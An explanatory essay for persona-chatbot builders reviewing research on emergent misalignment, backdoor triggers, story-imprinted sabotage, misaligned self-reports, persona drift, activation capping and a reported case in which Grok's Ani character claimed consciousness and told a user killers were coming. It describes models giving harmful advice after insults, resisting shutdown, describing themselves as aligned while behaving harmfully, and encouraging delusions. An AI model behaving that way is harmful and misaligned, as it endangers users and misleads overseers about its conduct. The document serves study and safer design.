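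Role-play training seems to make models less safe on average. *Beware of Your Po!* (2025) compares 95 models before and after each was fine-tuned for a different role. Their average role-playing score rose from 19.62 to 27.32, while their average safety score fell from 98.46 to 74.78. The risk varied with the character's traits, so the average is a poor guide to the risk from any one character.

Part of this loss may come from fine-tuning itself rather than from the characters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) cites earlier findings that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. But a model might also learn something from the character it imitates and apply it elsewhere. The most relevant research on this began with computer code.

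### The insecure-code experiment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The original GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code, but the fine-tuned version did so more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's Japanese press summary, *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある* (2026). Unexpectedly, its answers on other subjects changed too. When asked for philosophical reflections, it answered that AI should enslave humanity, and it sometimes gave violent advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour on many subjects after fine-tuning on bad examples from one. *Nature* published a version of the study in January 2026.

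The rate depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original figures as 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. The unmodified GPT-4o gave no such answers to the selected questions. The 6% is the fairer figure because the researchers couldn't favour questions that produced striking answers.

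As a control, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned on nearly identical vulnerable code but presented it as material for a security course, which changed the apparent reason for writing it. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the code alone can't have caused it.

Costa and Vicente repeated the experiment on four models, with secure code as the control. A judge model scored the answers to Betley's eight questions from 0 to 100, where higher is better.

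| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Training on insecure code lowered scores far more in every case, but the two Qwen models also lost several points from training on good code. A reader who compared only the first and last columns would attribute the whole drop to the insecure code.

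Emergent misalignment does not always appear. Nadaf cites a study in which it was largely absent across openly available models, and had trouble reproducing it too. In Nadaf's own fine-tunes of a 14-billion-parameter model, between 1.8% and 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, and between 4.5% and 8.0% after training on the same code with the educational framing, the reverse of the expected order. Experts are not much help in predicting when it will happen, either. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that experts in a survey failed to predict the effect.

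### A new character or a side effect

One explanation is that the model treats its training text as evidence about the author. The best-known theory of this kind is the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, in which assistant training selects the Assistant from the many characters a model can simulate. Later fine-tuning can continue the selection. An Assistant that keeps writing insecure code for people who didn't ask for it is probably the sort of character who harms people, and that sort of character also gives bad medical advice.

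Bayes' rule makes the idea more precise. Let $D$ be the training text, and suppose only two characters could have written it:

$$\frac{p(\text{malicious}\mid D)}{p(\text{careful}\mid D)}=\frac{p(D\mid\text{malicious})}{p(D\mid\text{careful})}\times\frac{p(\text{malicious})}{p(\text{careful})}$$

To use invented numbers, suppose the odds start at 1,000 to 1 in favour of the careful character, and the malicious one is 40 times as likely to write any given insecure program. The odds fall to 25 to 1 after one example, and after three they are 64 to 1 in favour of the malicious character. If a teacher has asked for the insecure program, both characters are equally likely to write it, so even 6,000 examples leave the odds unchanged. The software doesn't do this calculation. Training only adjusts parameters to reduce the loss, and the formula describes the pattern the result should follow if the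 theory is right.

The rival explanation is that the behaviour changes so broadly as a by-product of optimisation. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the insecure code more likely, and some of the most effective adjustments also affect unrelated behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* supports this view. It reports that models can learn the narrow task by itself, but that the general solution is measurably more stable and efficient. The two explanations could both be true, since a general solution might be efficient because the model already has a malicious character it can switch to.

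### Looking for the character inside the model

Nadaf tried to separate the explanations by asking whether anything like that character exists before the fine-tuning starts. The experiments used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an ordinary assistant model. Nadaf had it write a response under neutral instructions, then fed the same response back twice. One system prompt described the speaker as dangerously reckless, and the other described the same speaker as carefully cautious. The words were identical both times, so any difference in the model's activations had to come from who it had been told was speaking. For a response of $n$ tokens, the average difference is

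$$\delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(h_t^{\text{reckless}}-h_t^{\text{cautious}}\right)$$

where $h_t$ is the list of 5,120 numbers that the model holds at token $t$ in one of its layers. Nadaf collected these differences over many responses and variously worded prompts, and kept the four directions that accounted for most of them. Together the four directions make up what Nadaf calls a persona subspace. Nadaf did this separately for four unrelated subjects, including code and sports, and measured how far the results coincided. The overlap was 0.513 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and chance would give about 0.0008. So the model represented a reckless author in much the same way whether the author was writing about code or sport. Most of this representation was also distinct from writing style, and that matters here, since a persona chatbot ought to learn a style without the recklessness.

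The next step was to fine-tune the model on harmful data with the subspace removed. If the columns of a matrix $U$ are the directions to remove, perpendicular to each other and of length 1, then at each step the software replaced $h$ with

$$h'=h-UU^{\top}h$$

which subtracts whatever part of $h$ lies along those directions. A judge model counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. With ordinary fine-tuning, 27.7% of answers were misaligned. With the subspace removed throughout training, 0.0% were. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. Nadaf then did the reverse, adding the subspace to the original model without any fine-tuning. As the strength increased, the rate rose from 0.0% through 0.3%, 5.6% and 19.8% to 45.4%, higher than harmful training had achieved. A random direction had no effect.

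These results favour the first explanation, because the model had the relevant structure before it was trained on the harmful data. But they come from one independent researcher working with one fairly small model. The cure also stopped the model from learning the behaviour in the training data, and its score on the narrow task fell from 0.902 to zero. A builder who wants a convincing misanthrope therefore can't use this cure, and the treated model may simply have lost the ability to play a bad character. Removal after training was much less effective, eliminating only about 36% of the misalignment.

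The second explanation still has some support. Nadaf also measured which way the first step of fine-tuning pushed the model. The insecure code pushed it towards misaligned answers slightly harder than the educational version did, but the difference was only about 7% of the push they shared, and harmless chat data pushed harder than either on a comparable scale. Apparently most of the early movement happens whatever the text, and the writer's intentions add a little to it.

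### Bad characters and bad information

Training a persona chatbot on text from someone with an unpleasant character might do more harm than training it on text that contains plain errors. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* by fine-tuning two models on answers to questions about health, careers and car maintenance. Some training sets contained answers that were merely incorrect, while others contained answers that a model had written in character as someone evil, sycophantic or prone to confidently making things up.

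Training on the evil character produced much more misalignment than training on incorrect answers, which produced almost none. It also left the models' scores on a general knowledge test nearly unchanged, whereas the incorrect answers lowered them. A model can therefore acquire a bad character without losing general ability, so checking for a drop in ability won't reliably reveal the change.

The near-zero result for incorrect answers is hard to reconcile with other work, including Nadaf's 27.7% from one of the same models, though the data and definitions differed. Su and colleagues counted only clear intent to harm or control people, or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts, and excluded answers that were just rude or wrong. Their evil character was also exaggerated, far worse than most people anyone would want to imitate. The sycophantic character and the one that made things up may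 be more relevant to a builder, because those traits carried over to new subjects more strongly than malice did, and many charming people flatter others or state things they haven't checked.

Su and colleagues also trained models on 500 malicious answers to prompts that began with a trigger, such as "SUDO", and 500 harmless answers to the same prompts without it. The character appeared when the prompt included the trigger and was nearly absent otherwise. Builders of persona chatbots often put a label, such as the person's name, before each answer in training. This label is something like a trigger, so a test that leaves it out could miss behaviour the model associates with it.

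If fine-tuning selects a malicious character, the model should also describe itself as malicious, and sometimes it does. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B separately on six kinds of harmful data and asked each model whether it better fitted a description of an aligned or a misaligned AI system. The harmful-response figures below are the share of 350 questions for which at least one of ten answers was harmful.

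| Training data | Questions with a harmful answer | Chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice, extreme sports, bad medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% |

Weckauff and colleagues say that the models in the first row have coherent personas and that those in the other three rows have inverted personas, because they behave badly but identify as well-behaved. When the insecure-code model was shown one of its own answers beside an alternative, it recognised its own answer 97% of the time if that answer was harmless, but only 14% of the time if it was harmful. Preliminary measurements of the activations suggest that harmful behaviour and self-description are stored separately, so training can change one and mostly leave the other alone. These results are hard to reconcile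 with any theory in which the model adopts a single malicious character. They also mean that asking a fine-tuned chatbot whether it is safe is not a reliable check.

### Stories about other people

The experiments so far trained the model on examples of an assistant giving bad answers. *Story Imprinting* (2026) gives good reason to doubt that a novelist's fiction is safe to train on just because it describes other people in the third person. Its researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short synthetic stories, each about one person who asks for advice and another who gives it. In most of them, both characters are polite and the advice is good. In a few, the person asking suddenly becomes insulting, and the adviser still sounds friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. Every training example consisted of a request for a story and the story itself, so the model never saw an assistant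 giving bad advice to a user.

The researchers then had another model play users with everyday problems in twelve scenarios, none of which had appeared in the stories. The scenarios covered medicine, finance, home safety and three other fields. The simulated user either stayed polite or insulted the assistant midway, and every version of the model had 720 conversations of each type.

| Fine-tuning | Harmful advice, polite users | Harmful advice, rude users |
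|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.3% |
| 6,000 harmless stories | 0% | 0.9% |
| 5,900 harmless stories, 100 with sabotage | 0% | 16% |

Only 1.7% of the stories contained sabotage. When the researchers raised that share to a third, the model's rate of sabotage rose further. In one conversation, the model gave sensible safety advice about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, but after a rude message it recommended bypassing the breaker. A builder who tested the model only with polite questions would have missed this problem.

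The same pattern appeared in a second model, Kimi-K2.6, though less cleanly. Even without sabotage stories, that model sometimes gave harmful advice to rude users. The researchers read some of these transcripts and concluded that it took the insult as a rejection of its earlier, safe advice and gave in, a form of sycophancy that could easily be mistaken for revenge.

A character's unspoken preferences also carried over to the model. In another set of stories, the adviser gave good help with spreadsheets, but the narration hinted at dislike through pauses and stiff fingers. After fine-tuning on these stories, Kimi-K2.6 chose a spreadsheet task over comforting someone 16% of the time, compared with 43% after neutral stories and 66% after stories that hinted at enjoyment. Checking only the dialogue for harmful content would have missed the cause, which was in the narration.

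Which characters influence a model most depends on the character it is playing. The researchers mixed stories about helpful advisers with stories about dismissive ones and gave each type a nonsensical habit. When they heard "don't", the helpful advisers started talking about bees and the dismissive ones about crows. After training, the ordinary assistant showed the helpful advisers' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive advisers' habit in about 10%. The researchers call this the affinity effect, and it held when they swapped the habits. When a system prompt told the model to be dismissive, it showed the dismissive advisers' habit more often than the helpful advisers' habit.

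Opinions transferred in a similar way. In stories about moral philosophy, the researchers gave one side of a debate sweatshirts and cups from elite universities such as Yale, and the other side the same items from less famous ones such as Wichita State. When the elite characters argued for putting future generations first, GPT-4.1 gave answers favouring the future 54.8% of the time, compared with 27.5% when the researchers assigned the universities at random. The model's assistant seems to resemble the elite characters more than the others, at least in whatever way governs this kind of learning.

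For persona chatbots, the reversal is the most important of these findings. A model fine-tuned on a crime writer's novels may learn habits from both the detectives and the murderers, and the system prompt then affects which habits appear. An instruction to be cold and contemptuous could bring out what the model learned from characters like that, including behaviour that wasn't in the instruction. This is an inference, since nobody in the study trained a model on real novels, but it follows the experimental result closely.

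The researchers think their findings may conflict with the persona selection model. A story about two colleagues and a spreadsheet isn't direct evidence about what the Assistant is like, so it shouldn't change which character the model selects. And talking about bees when someone says "don't" is unlikely to belong to any character that the model met in its original training. Their alternative is that the model learns a link between an internal state and a behaviour. Let $L_T(x)$ be the model's internal state just after the trigger $T$ (an insult, for example) in a text $x$, and let $B$ be the behaviour that follows. Training on stories teaches the link

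$$L_T(\text{story})\rightarrow B$$

and the same behaviour then follows $L_T(\text{chat})$ to the extent that the two states are similar. An insulted adviser in a story and an insulted assistant in a chat produce similar states, so the sabotage carries over. A dismissive adviser is less similar, and so has less influence.

The conflict may be smaller than it looks. The affinity effect makes sense only if the model represents the Assistant using much the same mechanisms it uses for human characters, which is a large part of what Marks and colleagues propose. The effect doesn't fit the idea that fine-tuning chooses among ready-made characters, because fine-tuning can apparently attach an arbitrary habit to a whole class of characters, which the Assistant acquires as a member of that class.

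The numbers also may not apply directly to other training sets. The stories were short, repetitive and written by a model, and unlike a novel, a third of them were about people asking for household advice. Mixing in ordinary text substantially weakened the transfer in some experiments, though simple triggered habits persisted.

### Text about dangerous AI

If models learn behaviour from characters that resemble them, the science fiction and research papers about dangerous AI in their original training data could affect even a chatbot that its builder never fine-tunes. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch, varying only the text about AI in their training data. They then gave the models multiple-choice questions in which an AI assistant could take an aligned action or a misaligned one, such as avoiding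 a shutdown.

| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, subjects covered in the added text | Misaligned choices, other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Usual amount | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Usual amount plus misaligned AI (about 1% of the data) | 51% | 40% |
| Usual amount plus well-behaved AI (about 1% of the data) | 9% | 6% |

The added bad examples had a modest effect, and none on subjects they didn't cover. Good examples had a far larger effect than either bad ones or filtering. Marks and colleagues also recommend giving models positive examples of AI characters, and this result gives some support to that idea.

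Later training reduces the differences but doesn't remove them. After identical assistant training, and when prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the version with the usual training data still chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the version whose data included text about well-behaved AI. Oddly, the version with extra stories of bad AI ended up better aligned than the one with the usual data. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model whose training data contained more examples of it.

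The models were small, and choosing an answer in a multiple-choice quiz differs from threatening a user. Still, the study is another reason to avoid mentioning androids in a persona chatbot's prompt.

### From invented characters to a real person's letters

The experiments on code, advice and stories all used text made for the experiments. The studies that fine-tuned models on Dennett's philosophy and on well-known authors' books used real writing, but they measured the quality of the imitation and didn't report what medical advice the models gave afterwards. So any conclusion about how training on a real person's letters affects a model's other behaviour is inferred from artificial data.

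Real letters have one advantage over most of this data: they usually include the reason for what the writer says. If a man writes savagely to a partner who stole from him, the theft explains the savagery, much as the security course explained the insecure code. This advantage disappears if the builder cuts the letters into isolated answers. If a training example contains only a neutral question and the reply "I hope it ruins you", nothing in it connects the reply to the theft. Keeping the surrounding conversation in the training examples is therefore a sensible precaution, though none of these studies tested it on letters.

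It is less clear how much unpleasant material is too much. In *Story Imprinting*, 1.7% was enough, and that share of the roughly 450 answers in the earlier example of the novelist is about eight. But the experiment used 100 sabotage stories, and the paper cites work suggesting that the number of bad examples matters more than their share, so eight sharp answers are probably too few to have the same effect. A quarrelsome man who left several thousand emails, though, could easily have written a hundred attacking someone who had annoyed him.

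Odd beliefs are a separate risk that a search for nasty passages won't catch. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers with no harmful content, in subjects such as arithmetic and cooking. About 4% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned after training on mildly wrong solutions to mathematics problems, compared with over 60% after training on the most absurd solutions. The more strongly the model represented the answers it was trained on as false, the more misaligned it became. The researchers suggest that the misalignment comes from the inconsistency of asserting something the model still represents as false.

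The researchers also taught the model individual false facts, using two sets of examples. One set contained instructions to assert the fact and never admit that it was false. The other described a world in which the fact was true, along with the consequences. The second set caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Content filters flagged almost nothing in either set.

Suppose the source person believed that the moon landings were a hoax. A chatbot that imitates him has to say so. Fine-tuning it on bare denials might do more damage than fine-tuning it on the long letters in which he explains how he came to believe this, though that is a guess from experiments on invented facts. The cautious option is to leave such beliefs out of the fine-tuning and supply them by retrieval, which lets the model read what he believed without changing its parameters.

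Reading the source text carefully is worthwhile, but it can't establish whether training on it changed the model's other behaviour. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated search to find thousands of ordinary-looking training sets, each of only about 150 examples, that caused unrelated behaviour such as resisting shutdown. When machine-learning researchers read some of these sets and tried to predict a behaviour that each would cause, they were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was right 86% of the time on the same sets, which makes it a better screen than a person, but it still missed about one case in seven. According to Ye and colleagues, a set of examples of business skills used in training Claude Opus 4.7 made the model more dishonest, and its developer, Anthropic,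 discovered this only after release.

### A before-and-after test

The reliable way to check is to question the model before and after training. The builder needs three versions: the original model, the same model with an adapter trained on the source person, and the same model with an adapter trained on somebody else. For the novelist, the third version could use another novelist's interviews, with the same number of answers and the same settings. All three should run with the same system prompt, and the test is worth repeating without one.

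Builders are most likely to skip the third version, but Costa and Vicente's work shows why it is necessary. They had four models play 100 different people and answer each question in a morality questionnaire ten times per role. The consistency of repeated answers in the same role fell by an average of 75% after fine-tuning on insecure code and 60% after fine-tuning on secure code. Most of the 75% drop therefore comes from fine-tuning of any kind, but without the secure-code comparison it would look like the effect of harmful data. When answers did vary, secure code mostly moved them by one point on the scale, while insecure code more often produced a different answer altogether.

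The questions should cover subjects that the source text doesn't, and should mix requests for practical advice (medicines, money, electrical faults) with general questions about people and power. Sixty are enough to start with. The builder asks each question in three settings, one where the user is polite throughout, one where the user insults the chatbot before asking, and one where the question has the same labels and layout as the training examples. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues mention earlier work in which attempts to cure emergent misalignment hid it from standard tests, but it still appeared when prompts resembled the training text.

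A builder needs about ten answers to each question in every setting, because asking once will miss a lot of harmful behaviour. Weckauff and colleagues found that all of their models looked worse when judged by the most harmful of ten answers than by a single answer.

Two people or a judge model then score the answers without knowing which version wrote them. They need a rule that separates harmful advice from rudeness, like the one Su and colleagues used. If the novelist was rude in life, a rude answer that correctly tells the user to call an electrician is a success. Incoherent answers should go into a separate category, so that they aren't counted as malice or as good behaviour.

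The invented results below are for 60 questions and ten answers to each, which makes 600 answers per cell.

| Version | Polite user | After an insult | Interview layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Trained on another novelist | 0.8% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Trained on this novelist | 1.0% | 7.5% | 1.3% |

The polite column would have reassured everyone. After an insult, the chatbot gives harmful advice in 7.5% of answers, which is 6 percentage points more than the version trained on another novelist. To see whether this could be an accident, the builder should compare questions rather than single answers, because ten answers to the same question tend to resemble one another. For each question $i$, let $d_i$ be the share of harmful answers from the novelist's version minus the share from the other novelist's. With $m$ questions, an average difference $\bar d$ and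 a standard deviation $s$ of the differences,

$$t=\frac{\bar d}{s/\sqrt{m}}$$

If $\bar d$ is 0.06 and $s$ is 0.16, then $t$ is about 2.9, which chance alone would seldom produce. Training is also partly random, so two runs on identical data can give different models. *Story Imprinting* averaged its main results over four runs, and a builder should do at least two before concluding that training on the novelist caused the change.

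The next step is to look for the passages responsible, and the column that stands out is a strong hint. Here the builder would search the interviews for places where the novelist became hostile to an interviewer, remove them, train a new adapter and run the test again. If the rate falls to about 1.5%, those passages were the cause, and the builder can try restoring them with more of the surrounding conversation. If it stays near 7.5%, the cause is something more general in the training text, and finding it could take longer than the adapter is worth. The chatbot can still run without the adapter, using its system prompt and retrieval.

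## Watching for changes over a long conversation

A chatbot that passes every test in short conversations can behave differently after two hundred messages. Persona drift is a gradual change in the character a model plays over a conversation. It happens because $c$, the text the model reads before each reply, keeps growing. At the first turn, $c$ is mostly the operator's instructions, but by the fiftieth it is mostly conversation, much of it written by the chatbot. A model continues the patterns in the text it reads, so one mystical or threatening reply makes another more likely.

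A chatbot can turn a user's fears into statements by the character it is playing. Suppose a widow tells a simulation of her husband that she heard someone in the garden. The chatbot might reply "I heard him too", which is a natural next line in a ghost story. The man in the garden is then part of the text, and later replies will tend to treat him as real. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes a similar real case, in which a user began by discussing science fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that they were a character with supernatural powers and that others were watching them.

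### How long a message keeps its influence

The best measurements come from people whom long conversations had apparently harmed. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, analysed 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had become delusional while using chatbots. A language model labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion. The researchers then estimated how much each such message raised the odds of another. For the chatbot's message number $k$, with a probability $p_k$ of endorsing a delusion, their model amounts to

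$$\log\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}=\alpha+\beta_{\text{user}}\,z_{\text{user},k}+\beta_{\text{self}}\,z_{\text{self},k}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the baseline. Each $z$ jumps whenever the user or the chatbot endorses a delusion, then decays from turn to turn, and each $\beta$ determines how much it affects the odds. A matching equation covers the user's messages.

| Influence | Strength ($\beta$) | Half-life, in turns of the one influenced |
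|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| Chatbot on itself | 1.25 | 2.52 |
| User on themselves | 1.01 | 2.40 |

A delusional message from the user very strongly affects the chatbot's next reply, but only about 5% of that effect remains after two chatbot turns. When the chatbot itself writes a delusional message, about a quarter of the effect on its own later replies remains after five turns. Chatbots also endorsed delusions more often than users did, in 28.6% of messages compared with 15.3%, so these effects accumulated. Averaged over the conversations, the chatbot's influence on itself was the largest of the four influences, at 1.09 on the log-odds scale. From the average baseline, that would raise the chance of a delusional reply from about 7% to about 19%.

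These figures can't show how common such conversations are, because many of the participants came from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. They don't prove causation either, since both sides of a conversation may become more delusional if someone becomes more ill over a week for other reasons. The labels were also imperfect, as most human raters would not have flagged about a quarter of the chatbot messages that the labelling model flagged. Still, the results are a good reason to look at what the chatbot has already said, as well as the user's latest message.

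### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for drift in the activations of three openly available assistant models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. Each model answered 240 questions under each prompt, for a total of 1,200 answers per role. After a judge model removed answers that didn't express the role, the researchers averaged the activations over the rest. They did the same for the model's ordinary behaviour, using instructions such as "Respond as yourself".

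Next they looked for the direction in which the roles differed most. In all three models it ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to sober professionals, such as reviewers and consultants. The ordinary assistant was very close to the professional end. The researchers then defined the Assistant Axis by subtracting one average from another:

$$v=\bar h_{\text{assistant}}-\bar h_{\text{roles}}$$

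The projection $\langle h,v\rangle$ measures how far a reply's activations $h$ extend along this axis, which roughly indicates how assistant-like the model is at that moment. To check that the axis affects behaviour, the researchers artificially pushed activations along it. When Qwen was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally named its developer. When the researchers pushed its activations away from the assistant end, it said it was born in São Paulo. Llama and Gemma began to write mystical, theatrical prose when pushed much further.

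To see whether ordinary conversation could do the same, Lu and colleagues had three other language models play users in 100 conversations per subject, each up to 15 turns long. Coding and writing help kept the models close to the assistant end. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about whether AI is conscious moved all three tested models well away from it. In the messages that moved them furthest, the user demanded that the model reflect on its own nature or describe its experiences, asked it to write in a particular voice, or disclosed emotional distress. The last two are ordinary uses of a griefbot. A persona chatbot may therefore already be far from the assistant end when a conversation starts, whereas a general assistant gets there only by drifting.

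A model far from the assistant end is more likely to give harmful replies, but the likelihood also depends on the character it is playing. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role in the first turn and a harmful question in the second. The further the role had moved the model from the assistant end, the more often it answered the harmful question, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant end, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

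In Lu and colleagues' study, the model's position on the axis depended mainly on what the user had just written, which complicates the idea that drift builds up by itself. The user's latest message predicted 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. This is compatible with Mehta and colleagues' findings because the two studies measured different things. A practical question can restore the assistant's manner without removing an earlier claim about a man in the garden. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, Qwen had consistently complied with harmful requests while playing a criminal information broker. A run of how-to questions brought it out of the role, and it then refused the next harmful request in half of the attempts.

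The replies in the worst conversations would alarm anyone who hadn't read the earlier messages. When a simulated user insisted that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried, Qwen answered, "You're not losing touch with reality." It later called the user a pioneer of a new kind of mind. Llama endorsed another simulated user's wish to leave the world behind and did not recognise that the user was suicidal.

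### Limiting the activations

Lu and colleagues tried to prevent this with activation capping, which stops the projection from falling below a chosen minimum $\tau$. With $v$ scaled to a length of 1, the software replaces the activations $h$ at each step with

$$h'=h-v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\,0)$$

If the minimum is 5 and the projection is 7, nothing changes. If the projection is 2, the software adds $3v$, raising it to 5. The researchers set the minimum at the 25th percentile of the projections in their role-play data, which was about the assistant's usual value. They applied it in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

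Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. But the 60% figure comes from 1,100 prompts that told the model to play a harmful character, so it doesn't measure drift. Such prompts originally succeeded 65–89% of the time, so a 60% cut would still leave a quarter to a third of them working. The researchers also seem to have used the same tests to choose the best of many settings, which may make the result look better than it is.

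The evidence on drift comes from a handful of conversations that Lu and colleagues replayed with capping. Qwen no longer encouraged the user's delusions, and Llama recognised the suicidal messages as signs of serious distress. The user's messages stayed the same in each replay, whereas a real person would have reacted to the better replies. None of the models was among the most capable available, and the researchers switched off Qwen's reasoning mode.

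Holding a persona chatbot near the assistant end could bring back the assistant-like manner that its builder worked to remove. Qwen could still play the information broker while capped, though it steered the requests towards legal alternatives, so a role can partly survive. The study did not measure how much of a real person's voice would survive. A builder could try setting the minimum from a few hundred replies approved by people who knew the source person, but this is untested. It would also require a model whose activations the builder can change, which rules out most commercial services.

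### Training a model to stay in character

Another approach is to train the model by rewarding consistency. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had small models play a casual conversation partner, a student and a patient seeking help with their mental health. Without this training, the simulated patients tended to recover from depression within a few turns.

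The researchers used a judge model, $J$, which gives 1 if two pieces of text are consistent and 0 if they aren't. For a persona description $P$ and replies $r_1,\dots,r_T$, their first measure is the share of replies that fit the description:

$$C_{\text{prompt}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}J(P,r_t)$$

The second checks each reply against everything the character has already said:

$$C_{\text{line}}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\min_{i<t}J(r_i,r_t)$$

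Because the score is a minimum, a reply scores 0 if it contradicts even one earlier reply. The third measure uses a list of questions about the persona, such as whether the patient likes crowds. After each turn, a model infers the answers from the conversation so far, and the judge compares them with the answers in the description.

A model can agree with its own earlier replies without matching the character it was told to play. In casual conversation, Llama-8B-Instruct scored 0.99 for consistency with its earlier replies but only 0.62 for matching its character description. A builder who checked only for contradictions between replies would have missed the poor match with the description.

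Abdulhai and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the first measure. The judge scored each reply, and training made high-scoring replies more likely. Each reply was based on the whole conversation so far, so the model could learn to stay in character late as well as early. Consistency with the description rose by 58.5% for the conversation partner, 20.6% for the student and 37.6% for the patient, and it stayed high in conversations of up to 60 turns. The abstract's "over 55%" reduction in inconsistency therefore seems to describe only the best of the three results. The same kind of automatic judge supplied both the rewards and the final scores, so the model may partly have learned to produce replies that this kind of judge scores highly, although human ratings of ten conversations also showed an improvement.

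Making a model stay in character more consistently does not by itself make it safer. The simulated patient did well by staying ill whatever the therapist said, which is useful for teaching therapists, but the same training could reward a simulated father for staying bitter when his son mentions suicide. Abdulhai and colleagues warn that consistency is not a proxy for ethical behaviour. In the chat logs that Mehta and colleagues studied, the chatbots' consistency with their own earlier messages prolonged the delusions.

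Consistency can prolong good behaviour too. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) describes a conversation in which a simulated user treated a model as a soulmate called Johnny. The model refused the name and the relationship. It urged the user to get help and kept doing so in later turns, more forcefully as the danger grew. Before training a chatbot for consistency, a builder should state in the persona's description when the character must stop playing along. Otherwise the training will penalise the chatbot for stopping.

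### Adam Hourican and Ani

The BBC reported on Adam Hourican, a former civil servant from Northern Ireland, whose long conversation with a chatbot comforted him at first and later terrified him. Hourican, who is in his fifties and lives alone, had downloaded xAI's chatbot Grok out of curiosity. After his cat died in August 2025, he began talking for four or five hours a day to Ani, an animated character in the app. He said Ani came across as "very, very kind", according to *Musk's AI told me people were coming to kill me*, MyJoyOnline's republication of the BBC report.

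Within days, Ani told Hourican that it could feel and that he could help it become fully conscious. It then said that xAI was watching them both, claimed to have read the records of a meeting about him, and named people who had attended. He looked up the names, found that they were real, and took this as proof. Ani also named a real company in Northern Ireland that it said was following him. A language model can easily put real names into an invented story, so the names were not evidence that the meeting had happened.

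About two weeks in, Ani said that it was fully conscious and could develop a cure for cancer. Both of Hourican's parents had died of cancer, and Ani had that information. Events outside the conversation seemed to support the story. A large drone hovered over his house, and Ani said it belonged to the surveillance company. Then his phone's passcode stopped working.

One night that month, Ani told Hourican that people were coming to silence him and shut it down. "I'm telling you, they will kill you if you don't act now," it said, adding that they would make his death look like suicide. At three in the morning, Hourican took a hammer outside and found the street empty. According to SAN's *Grok told him he was in danger. He got ready for 'war'*, Ani then told him that the attackers wouldn't risk coming, and that it had already said more than it was supposed to. Ani had explained away its failed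 prediction and kept the rest of the plot. Hourican began to recover weeks later, after reading about people with similar experiences.

Ani is an invented character, and this account comes from Hourican and the reporters. Hourican recorded many of the conversations and gave the recordings to the BBC, so the account is stronger than one based on memory alone, but xAI did not respond to the BBC's questions. Without the complete log and Ani's instructions, an outsider can't tell how much of what Ani said came from those instructions, the model or Hourican's own messages. Hourican had no history of delusions or psychosis.

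The length of the conversation may also explain less of what Ani said than it seems to. Luke Nicholls, a social psychologist at City University of New York, tested five models in simulated conversations and found Grok the most likely to lead users into delusion. He told the BBC that it could say terrifying things in the first message. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) points out that Nicholls and colleagues used a script that adapted to the replies, which makes the comparison between models less controlled. If he is right about Grok, some of what Ani said needed little build-up. Two weeks of conversation would still have given it personal details to use, such as the cancer.

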